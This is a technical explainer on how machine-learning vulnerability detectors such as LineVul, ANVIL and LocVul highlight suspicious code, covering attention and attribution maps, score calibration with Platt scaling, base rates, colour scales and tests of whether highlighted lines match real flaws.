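A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Each token has a query, a list of numbers representing the kind of information relevant to it, and a key, a list representing the kind of information it can provide. The rows of Q are the queries and the rows of K are the keys. Multiplying them gives a number for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps these numbers in a reasonable range, and the softmax turns each row into positive shares that sum to 1. If the row for `run` has 0.30 in the column for `True`, then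 `run` gets 30% of its information from `True`. CodeBERT has 12 layers, each with 12 such tables.

To score a token, the tool has to add up its column, which holds the attention it receives from all the tokens. Every row sums to 1, so adding up rows would give every token the same score. Pintore and colleagues' formula for attention scores, taken literally, adds up the rows, but this is presumably a notation error.

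Accounts also differ on which layers LineVul uses. Fu and Tantithamthavorn say it adds up the scores from all 12 layers, while Pintore and colleagues say it uses only the first. The difference matters because the first layer computes its scores before most of the network has processed the code.

Attention weights are never negative, and they don't depend on the final step that turns the network's output into a verdict. Swapping the labels "vulnerable" and "clean" in that step would reverse every verdict but leave the attention map unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether such weights explain a decision at all.

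LineVul ranks the lines of a function by the sum of each line's token scores. On functions from 348 open-source projects, it detected vulnerable functions with 97% precision and 86% recall. Fu and Tantithamthavorn found that 65% of the vulnerable functions it correctly flagged had at least one vulnerable line among the ten highest-ranked, a measure called top-10 accuracy. Five other attribution methods, applied to the same classifier, scored between 52% and 58%, with integrated gradients at 57%. In the median function, a reviewer working down LineVul's list would read one harmless line before reaching a vulnerable one, compared with three or four for the other methods.

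Top-10 accuracy is a lenient measure. About one in six of the vulnerable functions has fewer than ten lines, so any ranking succeeds on those. In a function of 30 lines with two vulnerable ones, ten lines picked at random would include at least one of them 56% of the time. The figure also leaves out the functions that LineVul missed. LineVul's recall is 86%, so a reviewer would get a useful top ten for about 0.86 × 0.65 = 56% of all vulnerable functions.

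LineVul also reads only the first 512 tokens of a function. In Pintore and colleagues' test data, this limit cut off part of 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions. A display should mark the missing part as unread, since a reviewer may otherwise assume that the model found the uncoloured code harmless.

### From tokens to lines

Adding up token scores by line changes what the map shows, although it seems sensible because DeepVulGuard's users preferred marks that covered a whole line or expression.

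Summing attention over the tokens in a line favors long lines. In each table, the attention that a token gives adds up to 1, so the average token also receives 1. A harmless line with 30 average tokens therefore scores 30. A short line such as `strcpy(m, name);`, with 8 tokens that each receive three times the average, scores 24 and ranks lower. Dividing each score by the number of tokens in the line would reverse the order, giving the short line 3 and the long one 1. But it would also favor very short lines, such as a closing bracket alone on its line, which would need only one high value to reach the top.

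Contributions can also cancel out. Masking, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give negative values to tokens that lower the score. Consider this line of C:

```c
if (len <= size) memcpy(buf, src, len);
```

If a line contains a `memcpy` call that contributes +0.40 and a length check that contributes −0.35, the line scores 0.05 and will hardly be coloured. Yet a reviewer should look at it closely, because a wrong check before a dangerous call is a typical flaw. Adding absolute values instead would raise the line's score to 0.75, but it would also give 0.35 to a line with only a sound check, colouring code that made the function look safer.

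Pintore and colleagues compared line scores with the lines known to be vulnerable, both with and without the minus signs on token scores, and got very similar results. So cancellation probably matters little on average, though it can still hide a particular line. The simplest remedy is to rank by line but still show tokens that raised the score in one colour and those that lowered it in another.

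### Scoring lines without a function verdict

Some detectors skip the function verdict and score lines directly. *ANVIL*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, assumes that vulnerable code is rare, so a language model trained on a large amount of code will give it low probability. The tool removes one line at a time, has the model fill the gap from the code before and after it, and compares the result with the original line. This is related to the generation probability described in the first section, but here the model can also use the code that follows the line.

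The score for a line has four parts. The first is the average loss, which is high when the model gave the original tokens low probability. The second is whether the model reproduced the line exactly. This catches small differences, such as `>` in place of `>=`, that barely affect the average but can make a program read past the end of its data. The third is how unevenly the model spread probability across its ten most likely candidates for the first token. Vulnerable lines tended to have middling values on this measure, so ANVIL raises the score of lines in that range. The fourth is the number of elements in the line's syntax, because complicated lines leave more room for mistakes.

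Wang and colleagues tested ANVIL on projects that the competing detectors had not been trained on. They used CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, and measured how often a randomly chosen vulnerable line scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. ANVIL reached 61.8%, while LineVul and two other trained detectors stayed between 49.6% and 51.8%. ANVIL ranked a vulnerable line in its top three in 31.3% of vulnerable functions. On flaws published after the model's training data ended, ANVIL reached 68.6%, so its results don't depend on the model having seen the repairs.

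ANVIL is better than chance but a weak guide. In a separate test, counting syntax elements reached 55.6% without any language model. ANVIL also uses some labelled data, because some constants in its score were set with a collection of known vulnerabilities. Like generation probability, the score tends to miss common flaws such as `shell=True`.

It is also slow, taking about one second per line on an Nvidia H100, an expensive graphics processor. The vulnerable functions in the test average 141 lines, and a function of that length takes over two minutes unless the tool processes lines in parallel. Wang and colleagues doubt that it is practical as a stand-alone scanner, so they used it to choose starting inputs for fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of altered inputs. The fuzzers then triggered an average of 39.6 bugs in 24 hours, up from 36.2, and the combination uncovered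 two previously unknown vulnerabilities in SFML, a widely used multimedia library.

If line labels are available, a developer can train a model on them directly. In *LocVul*, Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues trained one model to flag functions and a second to write out the vulnerable lines of a flagged function. When the second model produces a line that isn't in the code, such as `copyString(buffer, input);` where the original has `strcpy(buffer, input);`, LocVul substitutes the most similar real line. Its top-10 accuracy was 82.8%, against 71.4% for the paper's own version of LineVul's attention method. LocVul took about 0.2 seconds per function and returned exactly the labelled lines for roughly 60% of the vulnerable functions.

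LocVul also returns a definite set of suspicious lines. Attribution maps rank every line without marking where the suspicious ones end, so the reviewer doesn't know when to stop.

*LineVD* (2022) describes another detector trained on line labels, which classifies every statement in a single run. An earlier tool, IVDetect, represents a function as a graph of connected statements and has to train an extra model for each function to find the part of the graph behind the verdict. LineVD avoids this extra training. But it was among the detectors that did no better than chance in Wang and colleagues' test, so training on line labels doesn't ensure good results on unfamiliar projects.

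Two further approaches lie between attribution and direct training. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) presents LOVA, which records a language model's attention for each line and trains a second network to recognise the patterns that go with vulnerable lines. According to the paper, simply adding up the attention only ranks lines by relative suspicion. The journal version, *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), was published in September. *An Information-Theoretic and Contrastive Learning-based Approach for Identifying Code Statements* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that needs no line labels because it learns from function labels which statements carry the most information about the verdict.

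### Choosing a method

The table compares what a developer needs to use each method, how much computing the method takes per function, and what the colour means.

| Method | What it needs | Cost for one function | What a dark colour means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | A convolutional network with a simple final step | One run | Filters that count towards "vulnerable" responded here |
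| Attention | A transformer and access to its internal values | One run | Other tokens drew heavily on this one, whatever the verdict |
| Masking | Only the score | One run per token, plus one | The score drops without this token |
| Shapley values | Only the score, if calculated by masking | 2ⁿ runs for n tokens, fewer with sampling | The token raises the score on average |
| Integrated gradients | A neural network, its gradients and a baseline | One gradient calculation per step | The token accounts for much of the rise from the baseline |
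| Line reconstruction | A language model for code | One run per line | The line is unusual or complicated |
| Training on lines | Many functions with labelled lines | About one run | The model classifies this line as vulnerable |

For a commercial model that returns only a score, the options are masking and sampled Shapley values. Masking takes less computation, but a tool that uses it should also hide whole lines and pairs of lines, or it may leave a function with two flaws uncoloured. Developers with access to the model's internals can also use integrated gradients and check that the contributions sum correctly. For a transformer, attention takes the least computation, and it did best in Fu and Tantithamthavorn's comparison, but a legend that describes it as the reason for the verdict would be wrong.

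## Whether a shade can be read as a probability

A legend may label the darkest shade "95%" only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 95 of every 100 places with that shade are vulnerable. Training a network doesn't ensure this. Wartschinski and colleagues, for instance, trained Vudenc's networks to maximise the F1 score, which rewards putting snippets on the right side of a threshold but does little to make the scores match real frequencies. They then reported accuracy, precision, recall and F1, none of which measures whether about 80% of the snippets scored 0.8 are vulnerable.

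### Testing the scores

To test calibration, a developer needs scored places whose true status is known, from code that played no part in training. The developer sorts them into bands by score and counts the vulnerable ones in each band. Here are invented results for 1,000 places:

| Score band | Places | Average score | Vulnerable | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 8 | 1% | 0.04 |
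| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 10 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 10 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 12 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 12 | 60% | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here every point lies below it, so the classifier is overconfident.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of places in it:

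ECE = Σ (places in band / all places) × |observed share − average score|

For the table, the ECE is 0.032 + 0.020 + 0.015 + 0.009 + 0.006 = 0.082. This average error is only about eight percentage points because most of the weight comes from 800 places that no tool would colour. In the three darkest bands, the error is 30 points. A buyer should therefore also ask for the largest gap (the maximum calibration error) or for the ECE of the coloured places alone. The result also depends on how many bands the developer chose, and according to *V-ECE* (2026), the usual estimate tends to be too high.

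A classifier with a low ECE can also be useless. About 5.2% of the places in the table are vulnerable, so a classifier that scored every place 0.052 would have an ECE of zero, but its map would be a single shade. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call this bucket collapse.

The Brier score guards against it. It is the average of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for a vulnerable place and 0 for a clean one, so lower is better. If every place in the table had its band's average score, the Brier score would be 0.0512. The constant 0.052 would get 0.052 × 0.948 = 0.0493, which is slightly better. The Brier skill score expresses the improvement over that constant:

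skill = 1 − 0.0512 / 0.0493 = −0.04

Replacing each band's score with its observed share, so that 0.90 becomes 0.60 and so on, lowers the Brier score to 0.0369 and raises the skill to 0.25. The order of the places doesn't change, so the classifier's original scores already contained useful information but were inaccurate as probabilities.

A Brier score means little without the share of positives. In *Beyond the Noise*, a master's thesis by Ning (2026), a random forest that predicts which static-analysis warnings are worth acting on scores 0.155. If half the warnings were worth acting on, guessing 50% for every warning would score 0.25, far worse than the forest. If a fifth were, guessing 20% for every warning would score 0.16, almost the same as the forest.

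The darkest band is the hardest to measure because few snippets reach it. If 12 of 20 snippets in that band are vulnerable, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With a sliding window, even that range is too narrow, because 20 neighbouring snippets may all come from one flaw. A calibration test should report how many separate flaws and projects the snippets in each band come from.

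### How far off real classifiers are

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) trained seven language models to classify C functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu, as vulnerable or clean. They measured confidence in several ways, from the model's plain output to the disagreement between several copies of the model. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 1.8 to 48.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the measure, and no measure was reliable for all models.

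They define confidence as the chance that the verdict is correct, whether that verdict is "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", so a function's vulnerability score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence. A map needs a different definition, and its legend has to make clear which of the two it uses.

Good detection results don't guarantee good calibration. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict ordinary bugs, found large calibration errors in many runs with high predictive performance. Models with more false alarms tended to have larger calibration errors (a correlation of 0.56), but one doesn't determine the other.

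### Repairing the scores with Platt scaling

The usual repair leaves the classifier alone and converts its scores afterwards. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here s is the raw score and p the corrected one. The number a sets how steeply p rises with s, and b moves the whole curve up or down. For the 1,000 places above, the best fit is about a = 5.9 and b = −4.5. A raw score of 0.90 then becomes 0.69, 0.70 becomes 0.41 and 0.50 becomes 0.18. The fit isn't exact, since two numbers can't match five bands, but the ECE drops from 0.082 to about 0.011. (This is flattering, because the same places served for fitting and testing.)

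As long as a is positive, the tokens stay in the same order, so a reviewer who works from dark to pale gains nothing. But a tool that coloured every token with a raw score above 0.50 must now use a threshold of 0.18 to colour the same tokens.

Fitting two numbers takes far fewer labelled examples than training a network. The examples should come from code that the classifier hasn't trained on, include enough vulnerable places, and resemble the code that reviewers will look at. The main constraint is the number of vulnerable places. Vudenc's data contain 54 fixes for remote code execution, so setting aside a fifth of them would provide only about 11 flaws for fitting the curve, even if those fixes produce thousands of snippets.

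Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted the curve on 2,732 functions and tested it on another 2,732. Platt scaling often reduced the ECE to between 0.4 and 8.6 points. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve, did about as well, but it can overfit when data are scarce. Temperature scaling, which only divides the score by a constant, gave inconsistent results and raised the ECE of CodeBERT's plain output from 14.6 to 20.3 points.

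The correction did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Before the correction, the models classified only 60% to 64% of the functions correctly, and calibrating a weak detector's scores can't make it a strong one. For the plain output of the four larger models, the largest gap stayed about the same or grew, even with whichever method did best.

### How rarity changes what a score means

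More than half of the functions in that experiment were vulnerable, whereas hardly any code in an ordinary program is. This difference matters more to a reviewer than most of the errors described so far.

In detecting command injection, Vudenc had a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 87.2% on data in which 12.2% of the snippets were vulnerable. Of 10,000 such snippets, 1,220 would be vulnerable, and Vudenc would find 1,064 of them. At 94.0% precision, it would flag 1,064 / 0.94 = 1,132 snippets in all, so 68 would be false alarms. That is 68 of the 8,780 clean snippets, a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

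Suppose the recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same while flaws become rarer:

| Vulnerable share | Vulnerable snippets in 10,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 1,220 | 1,064 | 68 | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 77 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 77 | 10% |

Every row uses the same classifier, but a coloured snippet is almost certainly vulnerable in the first row and probably harmless in the last.

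The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Vudenc's clean snippets come from files that once needed a security fix, so they may look more suspicious than average code, and a program that never uses a shell might cause fewer false alarms. An unfamiliar project could cause more false alarms, particularly if near-copies of the test snippets were in the training data. Snippets also overlap, so 77 false alarms may form only a few coloured patches, and a reviewer can dismiss each patch as a whole.

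Rarity also undoes calibration. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on the 12.2% data. If only the share of flaws changes, each score's odds change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new share / (1 − new share)) / (old share / (1 − old share))

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Lowering the share of vulnerable code from 12.2% to 1% multiplies those odds by 0.073, which gives 0.29 to 1, or a probability of 23%. At a share of 0.1%, the probability is 3%. In the Platt formula, this correction changes only b, by ln 0.073 = −2.6 for the move to 1%. A developer who can estimate how much of a customer's code is vulnerable can therefore adjust the scale without retraining. That estimate is hard to get, however, and any legend that states percentages should also state the share it assumes.

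### Calibrated confidence for single lines and tokens

Gros and Devanbu come closest to calibrated probabilities for individual tokens, though for a different kind of error. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write functions for up to 1,775 programming problems with tests. When a function failed, they used two stronger models to search for the smallest change that made it pass. They counted the tokens touched by this change as wrong, and tried to give every token a calibrated probability of needing an edit.

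They compared four sources of confidence. The simplest was the generation probability. For multisampling, the model wrote five more versions, and a token that survived in three of them got a confidence of 3/5. They also asked the model to rate each line itself. Finally, they trained a probe, a small add-on that predicts errors from a language model's internal numbers. These are the skill scores for GPT-4o's code, where 0 is no better than a constant and 1 is perfect:

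| Source of confidence | Tokens, raw | Tokens, after Platt scaling | Lines, after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Multisampling | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model's own rating | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Probe on a 7B model | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

After scaling, the generation probability had an ECE of 0.00 for tokens, but nearly all its values had collapsed to the average. A map based on it would be calibrated but almost useless, because nearly every token would have about the same shade.

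The probe did best on problems like those in its training data. On tasks from real GitHub projects, which were not in the training data, the best probe's skill for GPT-4o fell to 0.08 for lines and 0.03 for tokens, even though the Platt curve was refitted on those tasks. Multisampling scored higher there, at 0.19 for lines and 0.17 for tokens. So calibrated token scores are possible, but a developer can't assume they will carry over to a new codebase.

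These labels record whether code passed its tests, but an insecure function may pass all of them, as the thumbnail function would. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) instead compares models' confidence with the vulnerabilities in the code they generate, and describes itself as the first study to do so.

### One correction or several

A single Platt curve maps every score of 0.8 to the same probability. If 0.8 corresponds to a 70% probability for SQL injection and 20% for open redirects, the curve gives a value between them that is wrong for both.

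*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several calibration curves work better than one. The researchers had 14 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, repair bugs, repair vulnerabilities and revise code to address reviewers' comments. Global Platt scaling used one curve per task. Local Platt scaling grouped similar examples and fitted a curve to each group, with a fallback for examples that matched no group.

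The calibrated scores estimate the chance that a whole revision is good, so "fine-grained" doesn't mean a probability for every token. The term refers partly to where the confidence comes from. Most tokens in a revision are obvious, so averaging their generation probabilities hides the few that involved a real decision. With that average, the scaled scores for bug repair fell into a single band for five of the 14 models. The lowest token probability in a revision worked best overall.

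The table shows the ECE when that lowest probability is used as the confidence score. A revision counts as good if it brought the code closer to the reference solution. The averages are calculated from the published results for the 14 models.

| Task | Test cases | Global: range | Global: average | Local: range | Local: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 777 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.04 |
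| Vulnerability repair | 1,041 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reviewers' comments | 900 | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.10 |

Local scaling helped most with reviewers' comments, where reviewers can ask for almost anything. The repair tasks came from fixed sets of static-analysis rules, and one curve was nearly enough for them. The local figures are somewhat optimistic because Lin and colleagues report results for the grouping settings that worked best. They found that 20% to 40% of the new test cases were enough to choose good settings, which still means labelling 180 to 360 examples.

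The obvious first step for a vulnerability map would be to plot a calibration curve for each type of flaw. Vudenc has a separate network for each of its seven types, so one legend for all of them would be hard to justify without checking every network.

### Why attribution scores can't be calibrated

Calibration compares a score with how often an event happens. For a confidence score, the event is that the code at that location is vulnerable. A token's contribution in an attribution map doesn't correspond to any such event, and it can be negative, unlike a probability.

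In the earlier example of a function with two command injections, each got a Shapley value of 0.40 because the rise of 0.80 was split between them. Both flaws are real, so a good probability estimate for each would be close to 1. Adding a third injection would shrink all three Shapley values without making any of the flaws less likely to be real.

A developer could still sort tokens by their contribution, count how many lie on vulnerable lines and fit a Platt curve. The resulting score might be calibrated, but it would come from a new classifier that takes contributions as its input. The score would no longer show how much each token contributed to the original verdict, so the legend would have to change.

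### Choosing the colours

Even well-calibrated scores can mislead if the colours are badly chosen. The most important choice is between a fixed scale and one that the tool stretches to fit each file. Stretching sets the lowest score in the file to 0 and the highest to 1. The scores for this harmless function are invented. Values from 0.5 up to 0.8 get a medium shade, and values of 0.8 or more get a solid one.

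| Code | Score | Fixed scale | Stretched value | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def read_settings(path):` | 0.02 | none | 0.00 | none |
| `with open(path) as f:` | 0.08 | none | 0.60 | ▒▒▒ |
| `settings = json.load(f)` | 0.12 | none | 1.00 | ███ |
| `return settings` | 0.03 | none | 0.10 | none |

On the stretched scale, every file whose scores differ at all has a solid patch, even if the file is harmless. Conversely, in a file with scores between 0.70 and 0.95, the places scored 0.70 are blank. Stretching can help a reviewer who has to read the file anyway decide where to begin, but the legend should then read "highest in this file" and give no percentages. Reviewers who want to compare files need a fixed scale.

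A continuous scale suggests more precision than the scores have, since retraining alone can shift them, and few readers can distinguish the shade for 0.74 from the shade for 0.78. Bands avoid these problems, but a boundary at 0.8 gives scores of 0.79 and 0.81 visibly different colours. With bands, the developer can also print the calibration test results in the legend. For the table of 1,000 places, the entry for the darkest colour would be "12 of 20 such places were vulnerable", which is more informative than "high confidence".

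The threshold should depend on how much time the reviewer has. In the same table, colouring everything above 0.6 marks 50 places, including 24 of the 52 vulnerable ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 marks 100 places, including 34 vulnerable ones, and lowering it to 0.2 marks 200, including 44. Calibrated scores also let the reviewer compare the time a check takes with the time it is likely to save. Ning cites earlier research that puts a manual check of one warning at about five minutes. If catching a flaw early saves ten hours, a check saves time on average at any probability above 5/600, or 0.8%. That is far below the customary threshold of 0.5, although nobody could check everything above 0.8% in a large program.

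Of the 1,000 places in the table, 52 are vulnerable. At a threshold of 0.6, a display that colours unflagged code green, as VulDetective does, would colour 28 of those 52 green.

Red and green are also a poor pair, because roughly one man in twelve has trouble telling them apart. These readers can still rank shades of a single hue from light to dark, as can anyone reading a black-and-white printout. The code must stay readable under the darkest shade, and on a dark editor background the scale may have to run from dark to light. Showing the score when the pointer rests on a token, or marking the margin beside it, gives readers a second way to get this information.

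## Whether the colour falls on the vulnerable lines

A score can be well calibrated over thousands of places and still highlight the wrong line of a particular function. Nearly all tests of location accuracy concern attribution maps, so they provide little evidence about confidence maps like Vudenc's. The maps tested were mostly poor at locating vulnerable lines. Some results are hard to interpret because the researchers don't report what random colouring would have scored, and because people can reasonably disagree about which lines are vulnerable.

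### One overflow with several right answers

CVE-2016-1834 is a flaw in libxml2, a library for reading XML files. The function `xmlStrlen` counts the characters in a string, and `xmlStrncat` uses that count to append one string to another. On common machines the count can't exceed 2,147,483,647. With a longer string, the count wraps round to a negative number, so `xmlStrncat` reserves too little memory and the program copies text past the end of it.

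*Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) used this flaw to show how much attribution methods disagree. It applied three methods to the same verdict by ReVeal, a detector that represents code as a graph of its syntax, control flow and data flow. GradCAM is related to the class activation map, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and GNNExplainer searches for the part of the graph that matters most to the verdict. The table also includes LineVul's own map.

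| Line | What the code does | Part in the flaw | Coloured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Adds one to the character count | The count overflows | SmoothGrad |
| 8 | Returns the count | Passes on the wrong number | SmoothGrad |
| 14 | Checks for empty input | None | LineVul |
| 23 | Stores the count as `size` | `size` becomes negative | GradCAM, LineVul |
| 26 | Enlarges the memory block | The block is too small | GNNExplainer |
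| 31 | Copies the text with `memcpy` | The program crashes | LineVul |
| 32 | Writes a closing zero | None, since the crash comes first | GradCAM |

The three methods applied to ReVeal coloured three different places, and each highlighted something useful. The count goes wrong on line 6, enters the second function on line 23, and causes the damage on line 26. Ganz and colleagues call lines 8 and 32 false positives. That is clearly right for line 32 but debatable for line 8, which passes the negative number to the caller.

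Comparing the coloured lines with the patched lines partly measures how the maintainers chose to fix the flaw. They inserted a check after line 23 that stops the function if `size` is negative, and they deleted nothing. Some benchmarks label only deleted lines as vulnerable, as *Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?* (Marchetto, 2024) did for Java. By that rule, this function has no vulnerable lines. The maintainers decided against giving `xmlStrlen` a larger return type, which would have put the label in a different function.

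A tool can also flag the right line for the wrong reason. Flawfinder, a simple scanner that looks for risky function names, flagged the `memcpy` call where the program crashes. But its warning gave the variable `len` as the cause, and `len` has nothing to do with the overflow.

### What the common measures count

Suppose a function has 20 lines, two of them vulnerable, and a map colours five lines, including one of the vulnerable ones. The usual measures give very different impressions of this map:

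| Measure | What it asks | This map | Five random lines, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | Did the map colour at least one vulnerable line? | 100% | 45% |
| Line coverage | What share of the vulnerable lines did it colour? | 50% | 25% |
| Precision | What share of the coloured lines is vulnerable? | 20% | 10% |
| Overlap | Of all lines that are coloured or vulnerable, what share is both? | 17% | 9% |

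All four rows describe the same map, which does about twice as well as chance. Without the last column, a reader might think 100% is an excellent result and 17% a very poor one.

Random rankings also do better on short functions, which may be one reason LineVul's results vary so much between studies. Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported a top-10 accuracy of 65%, while *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) gives averages of 80% to 87% on its test sets. LineVul's top-5 accuracy was 39% in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) and 30% when Wang and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar projects.

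Top-10 accuracy also doesn't show how rarely the darkest line is vulnerable. In Wang and colleagues' test, LineVul put a vulnerable line first in only 4% of functions. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021), the paper that introduced IVDetect, reports an accuracy of 5% when the tool shows one statement, 54% with three and 73% with ten. A reviewer who sees a single black line will probably assume it is the vulnerable one, so they should ask for the top-1 figure.

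Another measure, the initial false alarm, counts the harmless lines that a reviewer reads before reaching the first vulnerable one. The 2025 comparison gives 11.6 for LineVul and 2.8 for its own model. In Fu and Tantithamthavorn's study, the median for LineVul was one. If 11.6 is a mean, a few very long functions could explain much of the difference between the two LineVul figures.

When LocVul swaps an invented line for a real one, the real line may still be the wrong one. *X-LocVul* (2026), an audit published in November, therefore checks separately whether a model invents lines and whether the swap improves accuracy.

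### Steering a fuzzer towards the colour

Ganz and colleagues looked for crashes instead of using patches. They used a directed fuzzer, which favours inputs that bring the program closer to chosen lines. They chose the ten most strongly coloured lines of each vulnerable function in old versions of libxml2, the Flash library libming and the image library giflib. They repeated each hour-long run five times.

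When a program crashed, they replayed the crash in a debugger with a breakpoint on every coloured line, to measure the share of coloured lines that ran before the crash and the distance from those lines to the crash. They define this distance in executed statements but report it in seconds. As a baseline, they coloured random lines in the same vulnerable functions. This baseline is demanding because the random lines are already in the right function.

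| Map | Coloured lines run before the crash | Distance to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |

Every method did better than randomly chosen lines on both measures. GNNExplainer nearly doubled the share of lines on the path to the crash, while the other methods raised it only a little.

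The differences were smaller in the search for crashes. Ganz and colleagues use a single number to summarise how fast the rate of crashes rose during a run. On libming, the four stand-alone methods scored between 2.00 and 2.16, and random lines scored 1.98. On libxml2, six of the eight combinations of detector and method scored between 0.21 and 0.26, against 0.25 for random lines. Giflib was the only library on which all of them clearly beat random lines, with 0.54 to 0.94 against 0.30, but an ordinary fuzzer with no targets scored 0.71 there.

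With lines from SmoothGrad as targets, the fuzzer reproduced six of seven known flaws two to five times as fast as an ordinary fuzzer. It reproduced the seventh in three and a half hours, while the ordinary fuzzer hadn't reproduced it after 24. But the ordinary fuzzer had no targets, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of targeting the right lines from the benefit of targeting the right function. Random lines would have been the better comparison here too.

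Unlike a patch, a crash is solid evidence that something is wrong. But a crash-based test is best suited to memory errors. The command injection in `make_thumbnail` would delete a visitor's photos without crashing anything, so this test would not detect it. The distance measure also gives more weight to the symptom than to the cause. In the libxml2 example, line 6 causes the error but is furthest from the crash. A line can also count as a hit just because the program always runs it, as with the opening lines of a function.

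### How much of the flaw the colour covers

For a broader comparison, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tested ten attribution methods on seven detectors. They used synthetic test programs and BigVul, the collection of real C and C++ functions on which Fu and Tantithamthavorn built LineVul. Their measure is line coverage:

coverage = (coloured and vulnerable) / (all vulnerable)

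For detectors that read code as a graph, it counts nodes. For those that read it as a sequence, it counts tokens.

They also distinguished the lines that trigger a flaw from the lines that a fix changes. In one of their examples, a program reserves 50 characters for a text and later reads 99 characters from it. The line that reads too far triggers the flaw, but the usual fix changes the lines that reserve and fill the memory. The triggering line is identical in the vulnerable and repaired versions, so training a classifier to tell the two versions apart does little to direct its attention to that line.

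For each of the three sequence detectors, the table shows how much of the fixing lines the seven strongest tokens covered. Cheng and colleagues also calculated a random baseline and the best score seven tokens could reach. TokenLSTM is their version of the Draper detector, with an LSTM and no random forest.

| Detector | Code | Random tokens | Best of five methods | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
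| TokenLSTM | Synthetic | 11% | 23% | 85% |
| SySeVR | Synthetic | 15% | 25% | 86% |
| VulDeePecker | Synthetic | 18% | 28% | 83% |
| TokenLSTM | Real | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| SySeVR | Real | 3% | 5% | 28% |
| VulDeePecker | Real | 3% | 5% | 23% |

Even the best method closes only 8% to 16% of the gap between random and perfect colouring. Some methods did worse than chance. On synthetic code for VulDeePecker, coverage was 11% for DeepLift and 18% for random tokens.

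Results were more mixed for graph detectors. GradCAM covered about 80% of the triggering lines for one detector, DeepWuKong, but the other four graph methods did worse than random colouring in most cases. On real code, for two of the four detectors, all five methods covered fewer of the fixing lines than random colouring did.

ReVeal correctly flagged two functions with real flaws, but none of the five graph methods coloured the line that needed changing in either one. In curl, a program for transferring data, the fix changed `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. In the network tool tcpdump, it changed a single bounds check.

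### Whether 62% is a good result

Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski found a much higher figure for LineVul in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025). They used the 937 vulnerable functions, out of 1,055 in BigVul's test set, that LineVul judged correctly. They calculated integrated gradients for every token, added them up by line and counted a line as marked if its total was positive. The marked lines included 62% of the vulnerable ones.

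This rule marks any line with a positive total, even 0.001, and doesn't limit the number of marked lines. A map that marked every line would cover 100% of the vulnerable ones. If a map marks lines at random, its expected coverage equals the share of lines it marks. LineVul's 62% therefore beats chance only if fewer than 62% of all lines had a positive total, and Al Debeyan and colleagues don't report that share.

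Marchetto reports the share of statements marked in a similar experiment with two Java detectors. For VulDeePecker, an approximation of Shapley values marked 69% of the statements on average and covered 66% of the vulnerable ones, so random marking would have done as well. For JavaBERT, it marked 49% and covered 58%, slightly better than chance.

Marchetto also measured how far each missed statement was from the nearest marked one. For VulDeePecker the average was 1.8 statements, but 69% of the code was marked, so there was nearly always a marked statement nearby. With a stricter threshold that marked 29% of the statements, the average distance rose to 7.2.

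The abstract of the LineVul study reports that 43% of the correct predictions rested on biases in the data instead of the vulnerable lines, and the conclusion gives the matching 57%. But the results section and its table give 62%, which would leave 38%. Neither 43% nor 38% can be read as a share of predictions. If LineVul marks two of a function's three vulnerable lines, the prediction did draw on the flaw, even though a third of those lines are unmarked.

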